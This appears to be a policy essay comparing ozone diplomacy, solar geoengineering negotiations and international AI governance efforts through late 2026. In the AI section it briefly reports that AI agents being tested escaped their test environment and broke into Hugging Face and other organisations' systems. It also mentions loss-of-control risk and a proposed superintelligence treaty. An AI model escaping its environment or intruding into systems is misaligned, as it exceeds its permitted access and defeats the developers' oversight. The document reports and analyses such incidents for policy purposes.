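According to the Canadian organisation ACER-ACRE, the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned most CFC spray cans by the early 1980s. With Finland and Switzerland, they formed the Toronto Group, which wanted other countries to restrict CFCs too. The European Community preferred to limit the production capacity of CFC factories. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) traces this position to European industry and the governments of Britain, France and Italy.

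Each side proposed a rule it could meet with little change. The Toronto Group's members had mostly given up CFC sprays already, and European factories had spare capacity. A factory that could make 100 tonnes a year but made only 70 could raise its output by more than 40 per cent without exceeding a capacity limit.

The two sides could not agree on controls, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members only to research and further cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) recorded that scientists had compared their computer models and found that the models predicted similar ozone losses for a given set of controls. Negotiators could then debate how much to cut without first settling whose model to use. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol that September.

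The smaller members of the Toronto Group kept the subject under discussion when American interest was weak. The Nordic countries drafted controls in 1983, and the United States backed the idea later that year, after its environmental agency got new leaders. UNEP also lists eight governments that paid for or hosted the talks on the Vienna Convention, including all six in the group. But these contributions do not show that Norway or Switzerland changed a great power's policy. The agency's new leadership explains the American shift at least as well as their influence does, and the Community moved only after the Antarctic discovery, heavy American pressure and a change in West German policy.

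### From 29 countries to all of them

The Montreal Protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. It took effect on 1 January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community as members. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that many developing countries did not join at first.

The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications to take effect, from members that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The United States and the European Community each used nearly 30 per cent. The protocol could have taken effect without one of them if almost every other large user had joined, but not if both had refused. The consumption threshold meant that the states doing most of the damage had to join, but no single one could block the treaty. The test-ban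 treaty, by contrast, gave each of 44 named states a veto.

Members also agreed not to import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later not to export CFCs to them or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. These rules worked somewhat like a climate club's tariff, since a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Taiwan is a useful test of the restrictions because it could not join the treaty but could avoid them by following the treaty's rules. It phased out CFCs largely to keep its export markets. The restrictions influenced other exporters too, though most countries also had other reasons to join.

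Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, about a quarter of the American level, could delay their cuts for ten years. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) also let producers elsewhere exceed their limits by up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output, partly to supply these countries.

China and India still refused to join. They argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In 1990 members meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory would have to spend $3 million on equipment it would not otherwise need, the fund can pay for it. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more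 than $4 billion. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting. China and India changed its position because their growing use of CFCs could have undone everyone else's cuts. Poor countries with small industries benefited from the same bargain.

The requirements became stricter as membership grew.

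| Meeting | CFC target for industrial countries | CFC target for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by the late 1990s | The same cuts ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty can have wide membership and still require a lot of its members. As in Gilligan's model, members had different duties, so rich countries could move faster without driving poorer ones away.

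The decision rules helped as well. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, members must try to reach consensus on stricter limits for substances the treaty already covers, but can vote as a last resort. Since 1990, a vote has needed a two-thirds majority to pass, including majorities of both developing countries and other members. The new limits then apply to all members without another round of ratifications. According to a United Nations handbook, the adjustments agreed at Copenhagen bound all members and took effect in September 1993. Adding a new substance is slower because each country has to ratify the amendment.

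When Timor-Leste joined the treaty in 2009, every UN member state was a party. The two ozone treaties now have 198 parties each. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) calls universal ratification a rare distinction. Scientists expect ozone to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica some decades later.

### Would a few countries have been enough?

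The United States would probably have cut its CFC use even without a broad treaty. Environmental lawyers had sued the US government to force a decision on new limits, and American companies that expected restrictions at home wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. Barrett also estimated that a ban was worthwhile for every industrial country, even one acting alone.

Substitutes made the cuts easier, but they were not readily available in 1987. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had slowed its research on alternatives in the early 1980s because it saw no market for more expensive products. The prospect of regulation created that market. Some users also found that they could do without CFCs, for instance by cleaning circuit boards with water. The falling cost of substitutes is therefore partly a result of the treaty, and counting it as a separate cause would understate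 the treaty's effect.

A rough calculation shows what wide participation could add. Suppose industrial countries use 85 units of CFCs a year and developing countries use 15, and only the industrial countries stop. If use in developing countries grows by 7 per cent a year, it reaches about 81 units after 25 years, nearly as much as the industrial countries gave up. At 3 per cent growth, it reaches only 31. The true growth rate is uncertain because poorer countries might have adopted cheap substitutes anyway, but China and India had their own CFC factories and fast-growing demand for refrigerators.

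The first large reductions came mostly from decisions by a few rich producers. Wide participation mattered more later, because it kept production from growing elsewhere. Securing that participation took money and trade restrictions, so the ozone treaty offers little evidence that an invitation to join would have been enough.

### A hidden source of CFC-11

Members report their own production and consumption, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no new CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking it for decades, but the leaks should have declined.

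In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, announced that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen. The amount in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012, so someone must have been releasing roughly 13,000 tonnes a year more than before, an increase of about a quarter. NOAA's stations were mostly far from industry, so the team could estimate total emissions well but could locate the source only broadly, probably in eastern Asia.

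Researchers narrowed down the source using data from two other stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in the far south of Japan. When the wind blew from some directions, instruments there recorded bursts of CFC-11 above the background level. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park used weather models to trace this air backwards. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest, because few stations elsewhere were close enough to industrial areas to detect it.

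The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and expanded its own monitoring. Two studies published in 2021 found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that eastern China accounted for a large part of the decline.

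The timing suggests that exposure changed China's behaviour. China already had a legal duty to stop the production, but its authorities acted on a larger scale after foreign scientists published the evidence. It helped that the data came from several countries, as with the nuclear test network, and that researchers did not need China's permission to collect them. But the American stations detected the rise first, and South Korea and Japan were useful chiefly because they lay downwind. One well-placed station near another industrial region might have added more than monitoring equipment in a hundred randomly chosen countries.

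### How one state could cool everyone

The most studied form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. Volcanoes have a similar effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a few years (LatestLY, *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*). The particles stay up for 12 to 18 months (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), so a programme would have to keep replacing them. If it stopped suddenly, the warming it had hidden would return within a few years.

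Stratospheric winds would spread the particles far beyond the country that released them. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a gradual programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first fifteen years. Dozens of governments spend more than that on defence. The estimate is based on specialised high-altitude aircraft that nobody has built yet.

Countries may also want different temperatures. Suppose five states want cooling of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0°C, and each can add particles but none can remove them. The fifth state will keep adding particles until all five get 1.0°C of cooling. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem. The unilateralist's curse requires somebody to make a mistake, but here the fifth state may be judging its own interests correctly.

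A state with the technical ability to carry out solar geoengineering might still fail, because other governments would soon notice a large programme and could impose sanctions, threaten the aircraft or withdraw cooperation on other matters. A small state would struggle to resist this pressure for decades, but a great power, or a group of states under its protection, would have a better chance.

### Switzerland tries twice

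In 2019 Switzerland and nine other countries, including Mexico, Micronesia, Senegal and Mali, asked the UN Environment Assembly, which is open to all UN members, for a study of geoengineering. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2019), a German foundation close to the Green Party, the draft resolution called for an assessment of the technologies and of possible rules for each by August 2020, with advice from an expert group. It covered both reflecting sunlight and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

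The United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil blocked the UN resolution on geoengineering, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019). The Americans and Saudis wanted any assessment to come from the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. Yet Legal Planet's *Governing Geoengineering at the United Nations* (2019) reports that they also seemed to object to the draft's mention of a recent IPCC report and of the severity of climate change. The Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* describes how the sponsors offered to reduce the study to a compilation of existing information. The offer failed, and Switzerland withdrew the draft.

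Switzerland tried again in 2024, with Monaco and Guinea as co-sponsors, as UNEP's *Proposed clustering for draft resolutions and decisions* shows. This time the draft dealt only with reflecting sunlight. *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*, an eyewitness account by the researchers McLaren and Corry, reports that the United States, with support from Saudi Arabia and Japan, wanted scientists in a programme linked to the World Meteorological Organization to lead the work, and considered it premature to discuss rules, ethics or security. African states objected to that programme and wanted information collected about the risks. They also wanted the text to mention a 2023 decision in which their environment ministers called for a global mechanism for the "non-use" of the technology.

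Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, add that Fiji and Vanuatu supported the African position, along with Colombia, Mexico and Pakistan. The European Union tried to mediate. Delegates could not agree whether to mention possible benefits alongside the risks. By the end, the chairs proposed only that UNEP write a paper on options for a database. The American delegates thought the text was too precautionary and the African delegates thought it was not precautionary enough, so Switzerland withdrew the draft again.

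Observers disagree about who was responsible. According to *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6*, by DSG, a non-profit that promotes debate on the subject, the African states strongly disliked the technology but did not oppose adopting the resolution. McLaren and Corry saw African delegates reject parts of the final compromise. Both accounts may be accurate if the African states were willing to accept an earlier version.

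More countries spoke in 2024 than in 2019, and their demands widened the range of positions. But the first draft had already failed with far fewer countries involved, so broad participation cannot be the main reason for the deadlock. The Assembly's preference for consensus gave any determined government a veto. McLaren and Corry think great powers used this veto to keep their freedom of action, since none of them seemed eager to deploy the technology soon. This is plausible, though the American delegates could also have sincerely believed that research should come before rules.

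### Proposals for non-use

In 2022 a group of academics, including Biermann, published an open letter asking governments to sign a non-use agreement. Participating governments would promise not to deploy solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, fund its development with public money or grant patents on it. By 2024 more than 500 scholars from 67 countries had signed the letter. Supporters argue that no institution could fairly set the world's temperature, and that the prospect of a technical solution would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Opponents reply that a ban on research could leave governments ignorant if a climate emergency or another state's programme forced them to decide.

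African environment ministers endorsed the idea of a non-use agreement in July 2025. *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, published by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, claims that close to sixty countries have now called for such an agreement or something similar, and reports that Vanuatu's climate minister wants one urgently. Most of those countries were included through the ministers' joint decision, so the figure doesn't show how strongly each government supports the idea. Still, these positions are awkward for researchers who justify their work as a service to the most vulnerable countries.

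At the next UN Environment Assembly, in December 2025, no government proposed a resolution on the subject. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) describes discussions in corridors and side events instead. The Assembly will not meet again until December 2027.

European governments have moved partway towards the African position. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, to reinforce a non-binding one that members of the biodiversity convention adopted in 2010. In *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, the campaigner Church (2026) welcomes the call but wants a permanent ban. She is less pleased with a UNEP working paper from May, which concluded that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution but called for more research.

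*Governance of solar radiation modification research*, from the British parliament's science office, POST, puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. Britain opposes deployment but is funding five small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $60 million from investors. A smaller company, Make Sunsets, launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded with a ban. The balloons were far too small to affect the climate, but the launch showed that a private company could start geoengineering without asking anyone.

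In *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock*, McLaren and Corry (2025) suggest that a promise not to deploy the technology might make responsible research possible. It would address the African fear that research leads to use, while leaving the United States free to do research. It would still have to satisfy both campaigners who oppose outdoor experiments and a great power that may want to keep the option to deploy.

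### What the ozone negotiators had

Governments in the ozone talks agreed that ozone loss was bad and argued about how quickly to act and who should pay. In the geoengineering talks, they disagree about whether the technology is a danger or a possible protection. The science of geoengineering is also less settled. Roberts's interview with Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, mentions estimates of basic particle behaviour that differ by a factor of two.

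The United States pressed for strong ozone rules, but in 2019 and 2024 it resisted even a study of solar geoengineering. Trade restrictions also worked for CFCs because companies wanted to sell them and the products that contained them. A state that cooled the planet would not need to export anything, and sulphur is too common for an embargo to work. Other countries could tax all of that state's exports, but this would cost them far more than refusing to buy refrigerators containing CFCs. The nearest thing to a substitute for solar geoengineering is to cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide, which is much slower and more expensive than replacing CFCs in spray cans.

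Partial membership would also achieve less in an agreement to renounce solar geoengineering than in one to protect the ozone layer. If half the world stopped using CFCs, the ozone layer would suffer less damage even if the other half continued. But if 190 states renounced solar geoengineering and one great power carried it out, all 191 would be affected.

Detection may be the easiest part of the ozone regime to reproduce, because satellites and ground stations would pick up a programme large enough to cool the planet. Giving the most exposed countries a bargaining position would be harder. China and India got their fund because they could have produced enough CFCs to ruin the treaty. Fiji and Vanuatu can make no similar threat, so they depend on persuading larger states that a programme without their consent would be illegitimate.

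## What wide diplomacy on artificial intelligence has produced

Since 2023, governments have set up two international scientific assessments of artificial intelligence, though they have never agreed on a UN study of solar geoengineering. They have also held four large summits and signed many declarations, almost none of them binding. Through summits and declarations, leaders can show attention by attending or speaking, or commitment by making promises specific enough to break. Neither is evidence that anyone kept those promises or that the risk fell.

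The catastrophic risks at issue come from misuse and loss of control. In 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by a frontier model able to help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government notice. Loss of control means an AI system acts in harmful ways its developers cannot stop. In a milder case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers such incidents engineering failures, not signs of an existential danger.

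The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their closest rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Google's main AI laboratory is based in London, which gives Britain some influence, but its parent company is American.

### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Pinsent Masons reported a more specific agreement that government agencies would test new models before and after release. The EU, ten countries and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined that agreement, but China did not.

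In Seoul in May 2024, a similar small group signed a statement on linking their government AI safety institutes. A wider group of 27 countries said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* found their statement lacked specificity. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable.

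The Paris summit of February 2025 gave much more space to access, jobs and the environment. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries signed the summit's statement but that the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson, by contrast, said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

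India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain signed the declaration this time, as did China, but it contained only voluntary initiatives. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Support for the main text | United States | China | What outlasted it |
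|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Government testing, a scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | A network of institutes, company frameworks |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries | Refused | Signed | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Company pledges on usage data and testing in more languages |

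As more countries signed the summit texts, governments wrote less about catastrophe in them. Supporters of small-group bargaining expect this kind of dilution, but the summits are weak evidence that adding countries caused it, because other things changed too. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the French and Indian hosts wanted to attract investment and spread the technology. Before that, the ministers at Seoul had failed to set any thresholds, even though slightly fewer countries took part than at Bletchley.

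### Institutes, reports and company promises

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government was already funding, but the summit helped the government persuade companies to accept testing. The United States, Japan, Singapore and others set up institutes of their own. The network that countries agreed to form in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya as its only African member. Its members have tested the same models in several languages to see whether different laboratories get comparable results. In late 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

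The institutes' work is the best evidence that this diplomacy has made any model safer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. American government testers found a way to take control of one of its agents, and the company fixed the flaw within a day. These improvements were narrow. They came from well-funded specialists in two countries, so they are little evidence for the value of having many countries at a summit.

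Testers also need permission from the country where the developers are based. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving the British institute early access to models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Britain had the staff and a promise from the companies, but the US government could still suspend the arrangement.

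The second lasting product of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by about thirty countries. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, giving officials without their own specialists an independent source. It does not recommend policies and has no enforcement role. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

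The Seoul companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so in 2023. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft released their first frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit opened, and xAI released a draft. The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. By March 2025, about twelve of the twenty companies that had joined had published a framework.

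Publishing a framework is easier than following it when a profitable model is ready for release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had frameworks before their systems broke into other organisations' computers. The frameworks may have prevented worse incidents, but nobody has shown that they did.

### What the UN bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts come from around the world and serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Under a consensus rule, either country could have stopped the panel.

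The panel reviews evidence and reports each year. It cannot inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. On 21 September 2026 it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Nobody is obliged to give the panel information, so that same day UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged outside experts, including those at AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with it.

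The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* quotes Guterres as later saying that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. He cannot have been counting every UN discussion, because the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI without a vote in 2024. The Dialogue nevertheless included many governments that the summits had left out. They could question those who possess the technology and compare policies, but the meeting had no power to adopt binding rules.

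The UN has helped to hold leaders' attention. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's opening week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Most of this increase would probably have happened without any UN body, because AI changed enormously over those nine years.

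### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders after Anthropic staff warned publicly about where their industry was heading. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he compares the warnings to three arms company bosses announcing that they were losing control of their products, and says governments would have intervened in that case. On 21 September, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

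*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) proposes that companies accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Its signatories want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses certain capability thresholds.

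These are sensible aims, but the text is not binding. Only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They named no thresholds and set no deadline for the institution.

Reports of how many countries support the call differ, partly because some count leaders, some count countries and some count people at a meeting.

| Date in 2026 | Number reported | What it counts |
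|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries | Signatures, including two from Finland and one from the European Commission |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | Signatures |
| 28 October | 31 countries | Participants in an online meeting |

The first figure comes from *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the second from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the third from *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (caleaeuropeana.ro, 2026). Romania's foreign minister took part in the October meeting although Romania was not an original signatory. Interest had therefore spread, but attending a meeting does not prove that a country signed.

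The original group included Germany, Canada and Australia as well as Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa. It had no Latin American members, and more than half its countries were European. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. Japan, South Korea and India were also absent. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country wanted to benefit from AI but needed other countries' help against risks that cross borders. This is a good reason for a small state to sign, but it gives the United States and China little reason to do the same.

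Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories misunderstood the problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. Negotiating a treaty would take years, while executives could already face prison, and their companies fines in the billions, under European AI law and existing laws against computer hacking. His proposal would be faster than a treaty if prosecutors were willing to act, but it would do less about a company that operates only in countries whose governments protect it.

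Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed leaders' calls at the UN that week but wanted practical solutions. Some officials doubted that Europe needed more rules. In October, less than three weeks after the head of the European Commission had signed the call, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

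Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that after the October meeting, the organisers asked experts from interested countries to examine possible international mechanisms. Many declarations lead to less, but the value of this work will depend on whether the experts propose something that a government could adopt or refuse.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

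France had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, but President Emmanuel Macron's declaration in November cited it. Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call, so the earlier campaign probably helped Macron find partners.

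Ten companies also signed, including Mistral and three large American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American companies were making a safety promise to foreign governments. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the US or Chinese government, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies also promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. If they keep these promises, a government without its own laboratory could compare the risks of different models instead of relying on each company's description.

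The published texts of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ slightly. The Élysée's version includes verification in its list of urgent priorities, while the Canadian version has the same sentence without that word. The difference may only reflect a late edit, but outsiders would need verification to find out whether companies had complied.

Some news reports also got the membership wrong. Global News listed Japan among the first endorsers, but Japan was not on the official list. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had taken part in the meeting, where she stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He also suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition of market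 access.

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Two and a half years earlier, ministers in Seoul had said they would work on such limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a Canadian law professor, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that voluntary promises had failed before because no regulator followed them up. This criticism is fair, although Seoul's deadline for publishing frameworks did seem to influence some companies. The Paris Call has no comparable timetable.

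### Oslo, San Francisco and Bridgetown

On 12 November Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent on AI. Their institutes will share methods for testing advanced systems, and their defence organisations will look for joint projects. Most of the text covers areas where ministers "committed to explore" working together. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. It could still give Norway useful knowledge, because the British institute is one of the few that have tested frontier models.

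Three days later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the supply chains behind AI. Anews lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to set up working groups on subjects such as security and AI adoption. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

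The San Francisco Declaration may make its members' access to chips more secure, but it does not require anyone to build AI more safely, and it might speed up development. Three of its members, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call only eight weeks earlier. A country can consistently support both, since it can want reliable chips and safe models. But these countries have had more difficulty getting a possessor state to join them in safety rules than it had getting them to join a supply agreement.

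On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people attended. The organisers did not intend to negotiate a treaty, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

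Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs an emergency switch to turn off a system it has bought. Both issues matter to countries that buy AI but do not develop it. Her emphasis on liability and control after purchase is more practical for Barbados than a duty to inspect laboratories in California.

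The summit also drew attention to how badly prepared many countries are. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed that countries share computing power through regional pools. Guterres hopes to raise an initial $3 billion for a fund to build expertise, but the summit's declaration named no donors. *Berliner Zeitung* found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing.

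### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was supposed to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not make either country's models less dangerous.

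Presidents Trump and Xi went somewhat further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least by the American account. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling more generally for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

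The talks involve the governments with authority over most of the leading developers, which no wide declaration has done since New Delhi. But they have not yet led to a published limit on what those developers may build, which shows that a small group can move quickly and still fail to agree on anything demanding. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the Shenzhen meeting as friendly but without a major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China was threatening to retaliate.

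### Has any of this reduced the risk?

| Initiative | Strongest commitment | Compliance so far | Evidence of lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul | Testing, and published company frameworks | Partial | Some flaws found and fixed |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | General principles | Hard to judge, because little is specific | None shown |
| UN panel and Dialogue | To study and discuss AI | Both have started work | None shown |
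| Finnish-Norwegian call | None that binds its signatories | Experts are to study mechanisms | None shown |
| Paris Call | Shared evaluations, warnings and shutdowns | Too early to judge | None shown |
| UK-Norway statement | To explore cooperation | Too early to judge | None shown |
| San Francisco Declaration | Working groups on supply chains and security | Too early to judge | Safer AI is not its purpose |
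| US-China talks | An incident channel and a dialogue | Too early to judge | None shown |

Trump and Xi announced their dialogue on AI four days after the Finnish-Norwegian call appeared, but the call probably did not bring them together. Senior American and Chinese officials had already met on 20 September, the day before the call, and promised further talks on AI safety. Xi's language about human control was almost the same as that in a Chinese governance proposal from 2023. Both governments had also seen the break-ins that alarmed Norway and Finland.

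There is stronger evidence that the call influenced the Paris declaration, because the French text cites the call and five of the first six countries had signed both. This shows influence among governments that were already worried, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to anything they would otherwise have refused, since in September both had already accepted voluntary safety measures at the White House. Google and Meta also accepted those measures but did not sign in Paris.

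## Whether middle powers can constrain the leading AI developers

The leading AI developers, and the two governments with the most authority over them, have been free to refuse the AI declarations signed since 2023. Three proposals go further. In the first, the United States and China write a binding treaty and other states join later. In the second, middle powers form a binding coalition first and use it to pressure both superpowers. In the third, middle powers form a club to pool their money and computers so that they depend less on either superpower.

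### A treaty that starts with the superpowers

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California have drafted a treaty of the first kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt work on AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely. Their argument has four steps:

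1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human aims, and even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.
2. No country can prevent this by stopping alone. If the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.
3. The halt must therefore cover every country, and the United States and China together have enough influence to bring in nearly all the others. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on states that refused.
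4. The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to check the other. They can do this by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

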